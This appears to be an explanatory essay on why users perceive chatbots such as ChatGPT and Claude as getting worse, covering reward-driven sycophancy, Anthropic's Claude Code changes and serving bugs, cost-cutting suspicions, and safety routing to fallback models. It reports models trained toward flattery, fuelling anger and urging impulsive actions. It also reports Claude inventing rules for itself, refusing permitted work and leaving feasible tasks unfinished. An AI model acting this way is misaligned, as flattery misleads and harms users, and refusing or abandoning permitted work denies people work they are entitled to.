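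Besides user feedback, companies use language models as judges that reward answers according to written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for 20 pleasant-sounding values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness still rewarded answers to users that "validate their views" and penalised answers that challenged the user's position. For each value, the researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with a judge that favoured the value, and other copies with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the second. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps.

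Three points is a modest effect, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random gave mixed results. Still, anyone who read the criteria could see that the judge was rewarding sycophancy. An engineer who knew only that the company had trained for supportiveness would think the sycophancy was accidental.

Rewards can also make a model colder. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They warn that the software needed to detect such endorsement would make errors that training could exploit. If it misclassified ordinary sympathy as agreement, a model trained with the penalty would probably become less sympathetic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 validated users less and that some users found it colder. Validating users less helped make the model safer, so at least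 some of the coldness may be how people who had liked the old manner perceived an intended change.

### How much the thumbs explain

The reward explanation fits the April update well, but the thumbs signal can't explain all of the sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries those included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. If OpenAI added the thumbs signal only in HH, the signal explains at most the difference between HH and GG. Ordinary preference data contains some of the same bias, so other reward signals may have made GG sycophantic, but OpenAI's posts don't cover that version.

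OpenAI also selected for approval after training. It A/B tested a handful of finished models with users and released the one they liked best and returned to most. This resembles Shapira and colleagues' procedure of drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, but with whole models instead of answers. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered users, the test would tend to favour a flattering one even if no reward signal in training had favoured flattery.

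Two things may explain why people liked HH in a test and hated it in public. People who complain online are not a random sample, and compliments that please at first may become irritating within days. Opinion was also less uniform than the uproar suggested. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT and classed about 10% of them as positive about it.

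ChatGPT's memory feature may also have added to the sycophancy, independently of training. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared models' answers to questions with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed in front. Across 14 models, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI had updated. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in ChatGPT, but they show that a memory feature can make a model more sycophantic while its weights stay the same.

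### Flattery, anger and impulsive decisions

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It is hard to tell whether the reward favoured all of these behaviours or whether rewarding flattery also produced some of the others.

Much of the reported change could be one tendency showing up in different settings. Suppose a user writes that he is furious with his brother and is about to cut him off. An answer that backs him up agrees with him, fuels his anger and urges an impulsive action at once. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reward agreement, the model can produce this answer without a second trait.

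Evidence also suggests that people directly reward validation in such conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude that risked giving users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions. In some of them, Claude confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote messages for them to send to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward built from that feedback would probably favour such answers even if traits were not coupled. The evidence is only a correlation, from a different company's users, and people may have liked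 those conversations for other reasons.

The explanation is harder to apply when the user hasn't made up his mind. Suppose he only wonders whether to see less of his brother, and the model pushes him to break off contact that night. The model isn't agreeing with anything he said, but users may also reward decisive, exciting advice, in which case this too is a rewarded behaviour. If they don't, something besides the flattery has changed, and coupling becomes a serious candidate. OpenAI doesn't say which kind of conversation it saw. The warmth experiment gives some reason to consider coupling, because training a model to be friendlier also led it to make factual errors that the training examples didn't contain.

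Rewarded behaviour can also spread beyond the conversations in which it earned a reward. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits from one of their settings often appeared in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another case in more detail. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of answers but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins.

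To find the cause, OpenAI compared pairs of answers to the same task, one that mentioned a goblin or gremlin and one that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt during training. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, as examples for later training.

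The reward favoured the goblins, and the same habit then appeared in places where nobody was rewarding it. By the definition used here, this is not trait coupling. Most of the bad behaviour of April 2025 may have spread in the same way, from praise for people's ideas to support for their grievances. Advice that pushes an undecided person into action fits this explanation least well.

OpenAI's two posts on the April update don't report an audit like the goblin one, or an ablation, which would mean training the update again without one of its ingredients. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that several teams examined HH's ingredients and found the cause, which was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. That is more definite than OpenAI's early assessment, but they don't describe any experiment behind it. For the behaviour that remains unexplained, OpenAI could repeat the goblin comparison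 with its 2025 reward signals. It would take pairs of answers to undecided people, one urging them to act and one not, and check which the thumbs signal scored higher.

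## Product settings, cost savings and serving faults

Coupled traits and badly chosen rewards both affect a model's behavior through its weights. A company can also make a model worse without changing the weights, either by choosing a different setting or by breaking something. The evidence for this is unusually good because Anthropic has twice traced complaints about Claude to its own changes and published the details, in September 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic was the company users were accusing, so its statements about motives deserve some caution. The technical details are specific, often embarrassing, and consistent with much of what users had reported.

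### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that developers run on their own computers. It sends requests to Claude and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as reading a file or running a test. It also adds its own system prompt, sets the reasoning effort and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. Anthropic changed all three in spring 2026. The dates below come from Anthropic's April 23 account.

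| In effect | Change | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| April 16 to April 20 | Length limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

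Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort in Claude Code because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. It also let subscribers do more before they reached their usage limits. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box inside the program. When users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, it added notices and a visible selector. Most people stayed on medium, and Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

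Some users who disliked the new default could switch back, but others never noticed the change. One developer on the forum Hacker News said he had lost about a day's work before he noticed it. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), people on the Pro plan could not change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's more general agent.

The bug of March 26 began as an attempt to save work. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit. Each request sends the conversation again, and Anthropic's servers keep a recent copy of it in a cache so that they needn't process it from the start. After a period of inactivity the copy expires, which makes it expensive to resume the session. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more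 than an hour. What happened instead was this:

1. A user came back to a session after more than an hour, and the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning, as intended.
2. The program then did the same on every later turn, although it should have done so only once.
3. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, that counted as a new turn, so the reasoning behind the current action disappeared too.

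Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing so. The constant deletions also stopped requests from matching the cached copy, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A user who noticed that Claude was forgetful and that their limits ran out sooner could easily have suspected two separate decisions to save money, but one bug probably caused both problems.

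The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

None of the three changes affected the API. A developer who sent the same request directly to Opus 4.6 in February and again in late March should have got answers of the same quality, even as Claude Code got worse. If a product gets worse while the same snapshot performs as well as before through the API, the weights are not the cause. The comparison has to bypass the product completely, because people who ran Claude Code with their own API key had also been on medium effort, judging by Claude Code's April 7 changelog, which VentureBeat cites.

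### A side effect without any training

The length limits matter most for the question of coupled traits. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

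After more complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect of each on a broader set of tests. It found a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and it withdrew the instruction. Anthropic doesn't say whether 3% means percentage points, and it attributes the damage to the length limits in combination with other prompt changes. A drop of that size on a single test is modest, and many users would not have noticed it.

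Opus 4.6 is a useful control because its score fell too, although it had been out since February. Someone who moved to Opus 4.7 on April 16 got new weights and a new prompt on the same day. If the code got worse, they could easily have blamed the new weights, and might have thought that training for some other trait had made the model worse at programming.

An instruction aimed at length therefore reduced a different ability, without any training. Anthropic doesn't explain how, but says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. A model can use the text between tool uses to work out what to do next, so limiting its words may also have limited its planning. A side effect on another ability doesn't prove that two traits are coupled in the weights.

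### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the earlier incident, in which three bugs in the systems that run Claude overlapped in August and early September. The incident involved no decision to trade quality for speed.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing servers for conversations of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and from August 5 some ordinary requests to Sonnet 4 went to them and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Sonnet 4 still answered these requests, so this fault differs from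 routing between models.

The second bug began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests it affected. In its first notice, which Willison quoted at the time, Anthropic blamed a rollout of its serving software and said the problem affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

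The third bug affected sampling, the step in which the software chooses the next token from a list of likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the likely tokens quickly. In December 2024 the company discovered that the most likely token was sometimes missing from the list when the software was set to always pick it. For example, if the model was about to write that the capital of France is Paris, "Paris" might not have been available.

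Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a worse bug. The approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Haiku 3.5 and suspects it affected Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4. It has since switched to an exact method.

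Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may not change whether it solves a test problem. The tests were also noisy enough to hide small drops in quality. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made complaints hard to reproduce. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code.

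These bugs also affected Anthropic's API, so comparing the app with the API would not have revealed them, though comparing Anthropic's service with another company's cloud might have. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The corrupted text didn't appear on either platform.

### Many small faults, one apparent decline

In each incident, users described one broad, inconsistent decline, but there were three separate problems. Each problem affected different models and different people at different times. A developer might have been affected by low reasoning effort in mid-March, then by the caching bug as well, and then by a dip in code quality after both had ended. Someone who kept effort on high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. If these two users had compared notes online,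 each would have had reason to think the other was wrong.

A fault that affects few requests can also affect many people. If each message has a probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, someone who sends *n* messages will get at least one bad answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.8%, that probability reaches 30% after 45 messages, which a developer can send in a day. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status notice it posted before the full account, said that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected. That described the requests fairly but gave little idea of how many users had met the problem.

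Once a message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation would probably go there too. The bad answers therefore came in runs, and an affected user would have had good reason to say the model had become worse overnight.

This pattern also makes it hard for a company to recognise a fault. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, an executive at a software consultancy, who pointed out that the public explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

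### The suspicion of secret cost-cutting

Many users suspected less innocent causes. A company might quietly replace a model with a smaller one, run the same weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing power, or make the model think less when the servers are busy. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation of this kind in August 2025, and it returned in spring 2026. By then, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), some users believed that Anthropic was saving computing power for Mythos, a larger model it was testing.

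There is a decent circumstantial case that Anthropic reduced Claude's quality to save computing capacity. Nolan reports that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April, and that the service had suffered a series of outages. An OpenAI executive claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity, though OpenAI is a rival with an interest in saying so. Stronger evidence came on March 26, when Anthropic announced that subscribers' five-hour allowances would run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, "to manage growing demand for Claude". VentureBeat says the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. The need to limit use at busy hours also gave Anthropic a motive to reduce quality.

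Anthropic has denied this each time. In 2025 it wrote that "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. It also told Axios that the lower reasoning effort had nothing to do with computing constraints or Mythos.

That last denial is hard to test, because less thinking shortens the wait, makes a subscriber's allowance last longer and also reduces the company's computing bill. The official reason has some support. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in February, before these complaints, it warned that deeper thinking could add cost and delay on simple tasks, and suggested medium effort for people who found that the model overthought. But even if the official reason is true, it may not be the only one, and a user quoted by InfoQ (2026) called latency "a convenient excuse".

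The order in which Anthropic restored high effort may reflect how different customers pay. The list of changes for April 7 includes API-key, Team and Enterprise users and customers of other companies' clouds, but not individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, who pay a flat fee. Anthropic says that it reversed the decision on that date, and by April 23 the higher default applied to everyone. Extra thinking earns money from customers who pay by the token, and Fortune (2026) notes a report that Anthropic had moved its enterprise plans to per-token pricing. When customers pay a flat fee, extra thinking only costs the company money. Another possible explanation is that businesses doing difficult work were the customers who most wanted high effort.

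So there is very little evidence that Anthropic secretly swapped in an inferior model. But it is largely true that for about five weeks, many people got less thinking by default while paying the same price, and Anthropic admits the substance of this.

The blanket denial looked weaker by June, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on requests about developing advanced AI. Less than seven weeks before the release, the company had written that it never intentionally degrades its models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model still answered such requests, but less well, and that users could learn of this only from a paragraph in a 319-page document. The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) lists rewriting the prompt and steering the model's activations among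 the possible methods. The limits affected roughly 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping others build dangerous systems faster, and nothing suggests that it was saving money. Still, the episode showed that a provider can deliberately weaken particular answers without telling the user.

### What users measured

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. On April 2, 2026, she published an analysis of her team's Claude Code logs, covering 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. It estimated that the depth of Claude's thinking had already fallen by about 67% by late February. According to Claw Times, citing The Register, the average number of files Claude read before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to two. TechRadar reports that a script for catching bad habits, such as giving up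 early or asking for permission needlessly, had gone from no alerts in early March to about ten a day.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed the estimate of thinking. Posting on Hacker News as bcherny, he said that Anthropic had stopped showing the model's reasoning in the program and that the logs on a user's computer no longer contained it, so anyone analyzing those logs could mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking. He also named two real changes, the lower default effort and, from February 9, "adaptive thinking", in which Opus 4.6 sets how long it thinks about each task.

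Cherny's objection is a good reason to doubt the 67% figure, which many people repeated online as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become. It doesn't explain the fall in file reading, because hiding the reasoning would not change how many files the model opens. That fall is better evidence that something happened, although it comes from a single team whose projects may also have changed. The alerts are harder to interpret because they depend on when the team installed the script and which phrases it searched for.

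The dates don't quite fit Anthropic's later account either, because the analysis puts the start of the decline in February, before any of the three changes the company listed. Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate for the earlier period, but Anthropic doesn't count it among the faults. Someone claiming to be the report's author replied to Cherny that the problem persisted with adaptive thinking off and effort at maximum. He alleged that Anthropic was varying the amount of thinking with server load, and that his team was getting about a tenth of the depth it used to get. The caching bug didn't depend on the effort setting, so it could explain some of what he saw from late March on, but not what he saw in the weeks before.

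Another popular measurement was much less reliable. On April 12 a company called BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test of how often models invent facts, and took this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an independent researcher, noticed that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had dropped from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from one invented answer. April 12 also fell between the end of the caching bug and the start of the length limits.

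VentureBeat reports that a user examined nearly 120,000 requests in his own logs and concluded that in early March Claude Code had cut the time it kept conversations in the cache from an hour to five minutes. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had made this change deliberately on March 6. He denied that it made the service worse, saying that storing a conversation for an hour costs more at the start and saves money only if the user returns to it often enough.

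### What outsiders cannot check

Logs on the user's own computer were enough to explain the cache case. Such logs record which files the model opened, how many tokens a request used and what settings the program sent. They don't record the numerical precision on the server, how busy it was, or which users a company had put in an experiment. During an investigation in 2025, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) from its programming tool Codex, and planned to remove another 80. With that many flags, two people who have installed the same version may be using slightly different products.

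Outsiders can repeatedly run the same questions through an API and test statistically whether the answers have changed, but this can't show why the company made a change. A smaller model would give the same answers whether the company introduced it to save money or to reduce waiting times. Only internal records, such as messages between managers or pre-launch test results, could establish the motive, and Anthropic has released none for the March 4 change.

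### Similar cases elsewhere

OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex when complaints increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, in September 2025. A group of engineers spent a week working only on this problem. They found no single large cause, according to the team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they took it out of service. A sampling bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

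The engineers also studied how Codex handles conversations that get too long, which it summarises and continues from the summary. The model performed worse the more often this happened in a session, and a growing share of sessions were long enough for it to happen. A user could therefore see a decline just by working in longer conversations, without any new fault. The engineers also found that neither two months of changes to the prompt nor two extra newline characters in every request had made Codex worse.

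That investigation was thorough, but it may not have found everything. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes a fault that OpenAI had shipped in the Codex program on October 1, a month before it published its findings. A security step that ran whenever the program started caused the fault. The developer reported the cause in January 2026, with benchmarks, and dates the fix to the next day. A company's failure to find a fault is therefore weak evidence that users imagined it.

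Complaints about several providers continued in the second half of 2026. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected a week of them from Reddit in late August. Users said that Perplexity's answers had become short and lazy, that DeepSeek's models were worse through some providers, and that Claude had turned terse. The cause can't be identified from posts like these, which only record users' impressions. Settings could plausibly explain the DeepSeek complaint, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and each company that runs them chooses its own hardware and precision.

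In November 2026, in response to accusations that Claude was sabotaging people's work, Anthropic offered another explanation for unfinished tasks. Edwin Arbus, speaking for the company, said that during long jobs Claude sometimes invents rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. The Russian report adds figures from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2. In repeated programming tests of medium and high difficulty, the model left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions, compared with 4% for the older Fable 5.1. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions.

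Changes to the instructions and to the software around the model could reduce these early stops even if the instructions didn't cause them. The difference between the two models may well come from their weights, with a better prompt only compensating for it. The April length limits were stronger evidence that instructions caused a change, because Anthropic could remove the instruction, keep the weights the same and measure the difference.

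## Routing: a different model answered

A user can also notice a difference because a second model has answered under the first one's name. The user is then comparing two models whose traits always differed, and neither need have changed.

Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the name GPT-5 covered five models when OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT. Many users thought it was a single model. Willison called it "a weird hybrid that switches between different models".

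### How a router decides

OpenAI has not published the design of its router, but a simple one could work like this. For each message, the software estimates the chance that the slow reasoning model would give a clearly better answer than the fast one. If the estimate is above a threshold, say 0.5, the reasoning model answers. A message that scores 0.49 goes to the fast model, but the same message with one more condition added might score 0.51 and go to the reasoning model. Two almost identical questions can therefore get answers that differ in depth, speed and tone.

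The company can change how often each model answers by moving *t* or by retraining the software that computes *s*. OpenAI trains its router on users' manual switches between models, on which answers people prefer, and on measured correctness. Each switch from one model to another is sudden, but this retraining could make the average answer better or worse over several weeks.

The usual reasons for routing are difficulty and cost. A reasoning model needs more computing power and can take minutes to answer, which isn't justified for a question about the capital of Peru. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that routing also lets a company keep using older models for facts that rarely change.

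Companies also route messages for safety. A classifier flags those on sensitive subjects, and the service passes them to a model that the company trusts more on that subject, or to one that is less able to give dangerous help.

Usage limits can also cause a different model to answer. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which answers after a user reaches the limit for the main model and does not appear in the model menu. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), it judges tone better and repeats itself less than the mini model it replaced. A user who reaches the limit could therefore notice a change in ChatGPT's manner even if the main model has not changed.

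### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older models from each ChatGPT account as soon as that account got the new one. According to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025), existing chats with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5, and those with the reasoning model o3 would open in GPT-5 Thinking. Someone who returned to an old conversation would get the next reply from a different model.

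The next day Sam Altman wrote that the automatic switcher had been down for part of August 7, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he promised changes to the "decision boundary", which determines which model answers each message. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* adds that some queries had not reached the reasoning model as they should have, so some people with hard questions got quick answers from a less suitable model.

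This is the clearest case of a routing failure that made a whole product seem less intelligent. It was also convenient for OpenAI to admit, since a broken switcher is less embarrassing than a disappointing model. The failure lasted only part of a day, but Goldman describes a backlash that grew over the following weekend. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told her that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Axios similarly said the fast model seemed a much smaller advance than the reasoning model. Other users missed GPT-4o, and a working switcher wouldn't have helped them.

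According to You, the Illinois computer scientist, the router might send parts of one query to different models, which would explain small contradictions within an answer. He couldn't confirm this, and it doesn't fit OpenAI's description of a router that picks one model for each query.

OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder reports that users who suspected a switch could also check which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

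### Emotional conversations

By then OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users. In late September 2025, after strong reactions to some of GPT-4o's answers, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing a second kind of routing. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. Turley said that the system decided this for each message and that the switch was temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

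ChatGPT didn't tell users when it switched models, so they would only think to ask which model was active if they already suspected a switch. The Decoder describes tests by a user called Lex in which harmless emotional messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. These tests are weaker evidence than Turley's statement, but such a system would likely catch many harmless messages.

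A rough calculation shows why. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% signs of suicidal thoughts, and 0.03% unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so together they make up at most 0.09% of messages, or 90 in 100,000. Suppose a classifier catches all 90 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so about 11 out of 12 switches would be mistakes. The 1% is hypothetical, and Turley's "sensitive and emotional topics" is a broader category than these three, but OpenAI warns of the same problem in its own measurements.

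On October 3 OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead whenever the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. It had retrained GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to respond better to people in distress. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, so people who had deliberately chosen it could still get GPT-5 Instant when they wrote about their feelings.

The two models behaved differently in exactly these conversations. OpenAI trained the new GPT-5 to encourage relationships with other people when a user seemed to depend on ChatGPT. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations of this kind found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. A user who wanted GPT-4o's company might well have said that it had turned cold whenever the conversation became personal. That could be an accurate description of the answers, even though GPT-4o hadn't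 written them.

### The end of automatic switching for free users

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users to the reasoning model on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted "to maximize choice".

Shortly after the August launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. If free users went back to their old habits in December, most of that increase disappeared for them. Altman's figures don't cover that period, so they can't show how far their use of reasoning models fell.

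The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives two reasons besides choice. Reasoning models cost more to run, and an unnamed source told WIRED that the long waits had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, which is compatible with both reasons. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change mainly as a way to save money. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, which fits that reading, although they may also be more willing to wait.

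OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day. A free user who began getting worse answers to hard questions could easily have blamed the new model's training rather than the loss of automatic switching, which had sent some of those questions to a different kind of model. Comparing free users with Plus subscribers would help separate the two explanations, because both groups got GPT-5.2 but only free users lost automatic switching.

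The Decoder notes that the change also stopped the router from sending free users in distress to models meant to handle such conversations. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on its safety tests. The effect may have been small, because these conversations had been going to an Instant model since October.

### GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex

The best evidence from a user comes from February 2026. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on Hacker News, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex, then a new model for programming, had worked normally from the morning until the afternoon, when it suddenly became much slower and felt very different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging in Codex and found that the model field of a completed response contained "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", a dated snapshot of an older model.

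OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that the company deliberately rerouted some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in that field under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic but warned that the system might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

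At the time, OpenAI mostly checked whole accounts, but it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. An account-level check would explain why everything changed for the subscriber at once. When OpenAI wrote its explanation, only the latest test version of its command-line program showed a notice when a user was switched to another model. Other versions were due to get the notice within days.

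The subscriber noticed a difference before finding a log that explained it, which makes this complaint much stronger than most. It is still one person's report, and people who felt a similar change but found the expected model in their logs had little reason to post. The subscriber later said the switch had happened again and the difference was now easy to recognise, but nobody tested this with the model's name hidden.

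### Fallback models later in 2026

Anthropic made this kind of switching a prominent part of Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Classifiers checked every request, and in Anthropic's apps an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the ones they flagged. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) call these safeguards "deliberately conservative" in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*.

The safeguards were especially broad in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone who asked it to explain a blood test could get an answer from a less capable model. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 would then have seemed better at health questions to many people, and the change to the classifier alone could produce that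 impression.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the apps show a notice when this happens and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The less capable model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users may find it harder to tell what caused the switch, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and remembered details from earlier chats.

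Anthropic also replaced its hidden limits on some requests about developing AI with visible switching. In its statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company promised to notify users of every switch. By autumn, newer models had fallbacks too. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 are rerouted to Opus 4.8, and some biology requests to Opus 5.5 are rerouted to Opus 5.

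Even professional evaluators can mistake one model's answers for another's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded switches from Fable 5 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had scored. Most evaluators used the API, where a flagged request produced a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. Two teams could therefore get different scores for Fable 5 on the same questions because one team's fallback had supplied some answers from Opus 4.8.

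### How many conversations contain a switch

As with serving faults, a small share of messages can affect many conversations. If a router switches 5% of messages independently, the probability that a 20-message conversation contains at least one switch is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 1% of messages switched, the figure is still 18%.

Safety routing is poorly modeled as switching each message independently, because sensitive messages tend to occur in the same conversations. In the extreme case, the service switches every message in 5% of conversations and none in the others. The share of switched messages is the same as with independent switching, but only 5% of users in 20-message conversations notice anything.

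The effect is larger if the second model stays for the rest of the conversation, as in Anthropic's apps. Suppose each message again has a 5% chance of triggering the switch, and the user never switches back. The second model answers message number *k* with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ. In a 20-message conversation, it writes nearly eight answers on average (39%), compared with one if each switch lasted for only one message.

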